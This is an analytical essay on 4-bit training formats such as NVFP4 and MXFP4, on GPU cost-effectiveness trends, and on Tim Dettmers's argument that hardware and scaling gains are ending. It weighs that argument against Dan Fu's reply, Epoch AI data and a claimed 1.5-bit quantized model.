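- **Random Hadamard transforms.** These add and subtract the values in a group so that an outlier is spread over all of them. The values 8, 0, 0 and 0, for example, become 4, 4, 4 and 4, which a shared scale handles far better. Because the transform can be undone, the product of two transformed matrices is unchanged except for rounding.
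- **Square blocks for the weights.** The backward pass uses the weight matrix turned on its side, so blocks that run along rows would give each weight a different rounded value in each pass. Blocks of 16 by 16 give the same value in both.
- **Stochastic rounding of gradients.** Ordinary rounding turns 3.25 into 3 every time, so a thousand gradients of 3.25 add up to 3,000 instead of 3,250. Stochastic rounding picks 4 a quarter of the time and 3 otherwise, which gives 3,250 on average. In the forward pass it does harm, because it makes individual errors larger.

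Nvidia has since used NVFP4 for its Nemotron 3 models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes stable runs of up to 25 trillion tokens. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, from Nvidia and elsewhere, combined the best parts of several published methods. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia branched short BF16 runs off the 4-bit run at three points to see how much the low precision increased the loss.

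| Model | Tokens | Loss above higher precision | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion weights | 10 trillion | under 1%, then slightly above 1.5% | FP8 | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
| Mixture of experts, 8 billion active | 1 trillion | under 0.6% | BF16 | *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* |
| 8 billion weights | 1 trillion | under 1.2% | BF16 | Agrusa and colleagues |
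| Mixture of experts, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | under 0.81% | BF16 | Agrusa and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 5, 10 and 16 trillion | 0.27%, 0.28%, 0.25% | first 5 billion tokens after a switch to BF16 | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only its "active" weights for each token.)

These runs make it hard to call 4-bit training a lie. The Ultra figures are the most direct test of whether training on more data needs more precision, and the gap did not grow as the data tripled. Kumar and colleagues' second formula predicts this result, which contradicts the January 2025 formula. Nvidia's comparison is a proxy, though, because switching to BF16 may not undo all the effects of earlier rounding. Letting the branches run longer gave 0.33%, 0.34% and 0.03%, so the last branch does not behave like the others.

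Other results are closer to Dettmers's view. Agrusa and colleagues found that even their best method failed on the 8-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens when every linear layer was in 4 bits. They also found that weak methods often look better than strong ones at first and that the ranking settles only well after 150 billion tokens, so short experiments can miss damage that appears in longer runs.

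The techniques may not carry over between settings either. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) covers MXFP4, a 4-bit format with blocks of 32 and coarser scales. In its tests, the Hadamard transform was the only technique that kept training stable with all three multiplications in 4 bits, and adding randomness did not help. The weight gradients were the most sensitive part, as they had been for SwitchBack.

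Closing a 1% gap in loss also takes much more than 1% extra tokens. In Nvidia's comparison of the two 4-bit formats on an 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4's loss was about 2.5% above BF16's and NVFP4's about 1.5% above. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. If the same rate held for the remaining gap, NVFP4 would need over 50% more tokens to match BF16, so it would have to run more than 1.5 times as fast to reach the same loss in the same time. A gap of 0.3%, as in Nemotron 3 Ultra, would require only about 10% more tokens.

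Recovering that last bit of loss may not make a model better at tasks. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's researchers tried switching to MXFP8 after 19 trillion tokens. The loss improved but scores on tasks did not, and they kept the version trained in 4 bits throughout.

### How much time 4 bits save

Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, can be used to compare a chip's speed with the training time saved. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 594 billion weights, 17 billion of them active. The company trained it on Nvidia's GB300, which peaks at 2.5 quadrillion operations per second in BF16, 5 quadrillion in MXFP8 and 15 quadrillion in NVFP4.

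Thinking Machines Lab used NVFP4 only for the forward pass in the expert layers, and MXFP8 for the backward pass. It reasoned that the two passes suffer from different kinds of error. In the forward pass, each number should be as close as possible to its true value. The backward pass averages over many tokens, so random errors largely cancel out, but a consistent tendency to round up or down accumulates over layers and training steps. The company therefore used stochastic rounding in the backward pass. It also re-quantized values there. In the usual form described by Agrusa and colleagues, re-quantization starts from the weights already rounded for the forward pass and regroups them into new blocks, so both passes use nearly the same weights.

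NVFP4 has three times the peak speed of MXFP8, but the method sped up training by much less. In the company's largest jobs, pretraining was 8% faster and reinforcement learning 20% faster than in runs that used only MXFP8.

Much of the difference arises because only the forward pass uses 4 bits, and it contains just one of the three multiplications in each layer. Even if training consisted only of these multiplications, tripling the speed of one would cut the total time from 3 units to 2⅓, a 29% gain in speed. The rest of the shortfall comes from work that the format does not speed up. After the arithmetic got faster, communication between GPUs became a bottleneck, and the company had to compress that too.

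Reinforcement learning gains more because the model generates tens of thousands of tokens for each attempt at a task. Memory speed often limits generation, and NVFP4 weights take up little more than half the space of MXFP8 ones. LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model with 30 billion weights. Generation took less time in both formats, and the model's rewards rose along almost the same curve as in BF16.

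Inkling 2 Small and its smaller sibling, Inkling 2 Mini, are evidence against the claim that 4-bit training does not work, at least for the forward pass. Thinking Machines Lab trained most of Mini's weights in NVFP4 and the last four layers in MXFP8, according to *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). The 8% figure supports the other part of Dettmers's argument, that lower precision will no longer make training much cheaper.

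More 4-bit arithmetic does not guarantee a large speedup either. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights, was trained with Nvidia's NVFP4 recipe for the first 4.5 trillion tokens and in BF16 for the remaining 1.5 trillion. The 4-bit stage was about 20% faster than BF16, although Blackwell chips multiply at least four times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16. SwitchBack achieved a similar speedup in 2023 by going from 16 bits to 8.

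## The 2025 argument that hardware gains are ending, and the return to low-bit models

Thirteen months after his thread on quantization, Dettmers wrote in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025), an essay of 10 December, that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and would no longer improve meaningfully. The essay is mainly an attack on the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do everything a person can. Dettmers argues that real AGI would have to do physical work, where specialized machines are already hard to beat, and he calls superintelligence a fantasy.

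### Why Dettmers thinks GPUs have peaked

Dettmers's hardware argument starts from the fact that a chip has to bring numbers from distant memory to its arithmetic units before it can combine them. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic more efficient but help much less with moving the data, which he says takes resources that grow with the square of the distance. For example, a processor's L1, L2 and L3 caches (small built-in memories) use the same technology, but L2 and L3 are slower because they are larger and sit farther from the arithmetic units. A manufacturer could easily put 10 exaflops (10 quintillion operations per second) on one chip, he writes, but memory could not supply numbers fast enough to use them.

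He also argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources, partly because new ideas tend to refine old ones. In his view, GPU makers got around this for a while by adding features that could each provide a gain only once: 16-bit precision, Tensor Cores (units that multiply small matrices), high-bandwidth memory, hardware for copying blocks of data, 8-bit precision and finally 4-bit precision. He says his paper with Zettlemoyer showed which formats and block sizes are optimal, and that manufacturers have already adopted them. Any further format would either save memory but compute less efficiently, or compute faster but take more memory. Better connections between the chips in a rack could still help, but he expected those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

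The dates do not quite fit this argument. Nvidia's P100 had fast 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016, and the V100 added Tensor Cores in 2017, so half the listed features came before the supposed peak. Only data copying and 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic are left to explain the gains since then, and a comparison of chips at 16 bits excludes 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

### Performance per dollar and per watt since 2018

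The research group Epoch AI tracks how much computing a dollar buys. It multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't raise a chip's score. On this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Nvidia's GB300 was about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100.

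Some of the gain from precision remains, because the GB300 is six times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16, not four times. Epoch AI puts the chip's performance at roughly 200 times the P100's, which matches its 4-bit speed. Dividing by 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 therefore gives its 16-bit performance per dollar.

Epoch AI's figures do not include the V100, the leading AI chip of 2018. The GB300 is 20 times as fast as the V100 in 16 bits and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did. If the V100 cost at least as much as the P100 it replaced, the GB300 does at least 20 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 3.6 times as much 16-bit work per dollar as the V100.

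| Chip | Performance per dollar, Epoch AI's measure (H100 in 2025 = 1) | 16-bit performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| V100 (2017) | at most 0.43 | at most 0.43 |
| A100 (2020) | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| H100 (2022) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GB200 (2024) | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| GB300 (2025) | 2.33 | 1.55 |

Even without counting gains from lower precision, performance per cost has risen by at least 20% a year on average, so it did not peak in 2018. But the last row of the table supports Dettmers. The GB300 costs more than the GB200 and is no faster in 16 bits, so all of its advantage comes from 4-bit arithmetic, the feature he said was the last.

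Gains in energy efficiency have also slowed. The V100 performed about 0.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt at its rated 300 watts. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the H100 at up to 1.4 trillion. The GB200 reaches 2.1 trillion at 1,200 watts, but the GB300 reaches only 1.8 trillion at 1,400 watts. Efficiency rose fivefold in the seven years from the V100 to the GB200, or about 26% a year, well below the long-run rate of 40%.

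Hardware gains look better when measured by speed per chip. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit speed rose by 36% a year, with number formats and Tensor Cores adding more. But a Blackwell GPU consists of two large joined pieces of silicon, and buyers pay for both.

Dettmers's point about moving data holds up better than his date. The GB300 can read 8 terabytes per second from memory, about nine times the V100's 0.9, while its 16-bit arithmetic is 20 times as fast. By the same reasoning as before, memory bandwidth per dollar is at least 1.6 times what it was with the V100 and about 1.5 times what it was with the H100. New chips have therefore helped much less with generating text for a single user, where reading the weights is the bottleneck, than with training a model.

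Newer data complicate this a little. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Li's index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Most of the growth came from buying more chips, but inference capacity per unit of 8-bit computing also rose to about 1.8 times its level a year before. The rack-level improvements that Dettmers expected to last into 2026 could explain some of that increase.

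Chip prices also depend on profit margins, not only on technology. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 on Epoch AI's scale, two and a half times the GB300's score. But Epoch AI uses what Google pays to have the chip made, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. If competition cut that margin, computing would get cheaper even if chips stopped improving.

### Whether today's formats are optimal

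Dettmers's paper with Zettlemoyer cannot support the claim that current hardware formats are optimal. It rounded only the weights, whereas a chip that multiplies in 4 bits must also round the activations, including the outliers. The quality of a hardware format also depends on speed, energy and chip area, which the paper did not optimize for.

Nvidia also did not adopt the paper's settings. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer favored blocks of 64 to 128 weights, while NVFP4 has blocks of 16 and uses more memory for scales. Blocks of 64 leave room for about 6% more weights, so if only weight storage mattered, Nvidia's choice would look slightly wasteful unless the shorter blocks improved accuracy enough. Short blocks make more sense for activations, because of their outliers. Nvidia also chose FP4 levels, which were clearly less accurate than NF4 in the QLoRA experiments but are much easier to multiply.

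Block design continued to matter after the paper came out. Although MXFP4 and NVFP4 are both 4-bit floating-point formats with block scales, MXFP4 needed many more training tokens to reach the same loss. The first such format to work well is probably not the best possible one.

The weaker claim that lower precision is a finite source of gains still holds, even if nobody has found the best 4-bit format. Starting from 16 bits, a manufacturer can halve the precision only four times before reaching a single bit, and Nvidia has already halved it twice.

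### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego, answered within days. Fu also leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs, at the cloud company Together AI. According to the company's summary, *Research POV* (Together AI, 2025), he argued that developers waste most of the hardware they already have. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use about 20% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, and inference often uses less than 10%. He expected large gains from designing software and hardware together, and from training in FP4.

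The inference figure is weaker evidence than it looks. An H100 needs about 295 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy with 16-bit weights. With 15 users, it can use at most 15 ÷ 295 ≈ 5% of its arithmetic speed, however good the software is. Dettmers's account of memory would predict this low utilization. Programmers can still raise utilization by serving more users together or storing the weights in fewer bits, but faster arithmetic would barely help.

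Fu's argument is stronger for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit. Raising utilization from 20% to 40% would halve the number of chips needed for a run of a given length. But this too is a gain developers can make only once. Going from 20% to perfect utilization would multiply useful computing by five, and Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020. Fu's headroom therefore equals roughly one year of growth, and less in practice, because even well-tuned matrix multiplications fall short of a chip's advertised peak.

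Fu also pointed out that the models of late 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so the effect of clusters with 100,000 or more of the latest GPUs had yet to appear. This is a reason to expect further progress for a while, however the next generation of chips turns out. It is consistent with Dettmers's estimate that scaling had another year or two left.

The two men agreed more about software than the titles of their pieces suggest. Dettmers's essay says that better inference software could let people run models of about 300 billion weights as efficiently as the leading labs run theirs. He presents this as a threat to the labs because their expensive infrastructure would lose much of its advantage. In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a joint interview The MAD Podcast published in January 2026, they also agreed that AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it, and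 that the benefits of AI agents depend on how well people direct them.

### One or two more years of scaling

Dettmers has twice estimated how long scaling can continue. In November 2024 he expected larger data centers to remain a way forward for about two years. In December 2025 he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years" because he thought further improvements would become physically infeasible. The first period ended around November 2026, and the second ends between December 2026 and December 2027.

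He reasoned that better GPUs used to offset the exponential growth in what scaling requires, and no longer did. Epoch AI's sales data show otherwise for the year he wrote. Spending on AI chips rose from $38.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a factor of 1.6. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 1.8, or 1.5 if the GB300 is counted only at its 16-bit speed. So better chips contributed about as much as extra money to the growth in total performance bought. But the year was unusually good because buyers were switching to Blackwell. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar had grown by only 6% a year.

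Companies are still building AI computing capacity. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's November 2026 publications add that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that the computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled from one quarter to the next.

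More compute also still seems to produce better models. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend on the company's internal capabilities index, which Google credited to more compute and organizational investment. This was almost two years into the period in which Dettmers had expected larger data centers to keep producing gains.

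Google's model is evidence that scaling had not run out by then, but it doesn't establish much more. Google named two causes, and separating them would require a second model trained by the same organization with less compute. A higher score also doesn't show how much the improvement cost, which is Dettmers's main concern. He has always accepted that more compute makes models better, but he forecasts that the next increase will soon be too expensive or physically impossible. That could still happen in 2027 even if a model succeeds in 2026.

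Outsiders would also struggle to see a slowdown in training itself. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Given the chip sales, companies had probably trained larger models without publishing the numbers.

### Running a model at 1.5 bits per weight

Nine months after the essay, Dettmers announced results at much lower precision than the 4 bits he had called the limit. His lab had let an AI agent work without feedback to improve the lab's inference software for Apple computers. The improved software ran Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights, at 1.5 bits per weight and 450 tokens per second.

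The speed is plausible. The "A3B" in the name means that the model uses about 3 billion weights for each token, which take up 0.56 GB at 1.5 bits each. Reading them 450 times a second requires about 250 GB per second, and Apple's fastest laptop chips can read more than twice that. The same speed would require 675 GB per second at 4 bits and 2,700 GB per second at 16 bits. Low precision and the model's design both matter a great deal. If all 35 billion weights were active, 250 GB per second would allow fewer than 40 tokens per second.

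Dettmers's hardware argument also allows for this kind of gain. The chip reads fewer bytes but does extra work to unpack them, which saves memory but makes computation less efficient. In the essay he treated such trade-offs as trivial, but they are very useful on a computer with spare processing power and too little memory, though they don't make training cheaper.

An average of 1.5 bits per weight is hard to reach, since even three-valued weights usually take slightly more than that, not counting scales. FriendliAI's *Quantization details* describes another compressed version of the same Qwen model, with 2-bit expert weights and a 16-bit scale for every 128 of them, which makes 2.125 bits per expert weight. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Escha-W2* describes a third "2-bit" version that stores some expert weights in 3 bits and the dense layers in 8. It takes up 12.3 GB, or about 2.8 bits per weight on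 average.

Dettmers says the model needs about a tenth of the usual memory, which suggests that his 1.5-bit figure covers the whole model. If so, the weights take only 6.6 GB, which leaves little room to store sensitive layers at higher precision. Keeping just 5% of the weights in 8 bits would use 0.4 of the 1.5 bits and leave the other weights with an average of less than 1.2 bits, including scales.

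Dettmers calls the model's output at that size high-quality, but the passage that announces the result gives no test scores and does not name the quantization method, which would greatly affect quality. A model that works at 4 bits may not work at 1.5. Under Kumar and colleagues' formula for simple rounding after training, going from 4 bits to 1.5 multiplies the added loss by about 70, so a barely noticeable increase of 0.01 would become about 0.7, enough to double the model's perplexity. The formula may not hold at such low precision, and methods that use calibration data or quantization-aware training could do far better than simple rounding, as GPTQ did at 2 and 3 bits.

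Comparing the compressed model with its own 16-bit version would show how much the compression degraded it. Judging whether 1.5 bits are a good use of memory requires comparing it with other models that fit in the same 6.6 GB. A model with about 13 billion weights would fit at 4 bits, so the 35-billion model has to score higher than the best model of that size. Speed needs a separate comparison. A 13-billion model that used all its weights for each token would read nearly 12 times as much data as Qwen, but a mixture of experts of the same size might read no more than Qwen does.

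Dettmers also says the lab's software can run DeepSeek V4.1, with 550 billion weights, on a machine with 128 GB of memory, and Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, with 125 billion, on a single 24 GB GPU. At 1.5 bits per weight, DeepSeek's weights would take 103 GB and Qwen's 23.4 GB. Qwen would leave very little space on the GPU for the conversation cache, unless part of the model stays in the computer's main memory.

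He compares Flash Next with its popular smaller sibling, which has 27 billion weights. In 23.4 GB, the smaller model could use 6.9 bits per weight, and rounding does almost no harm at that precision. The owner of a 24 GB card needs to know which of the two models gives better answers.
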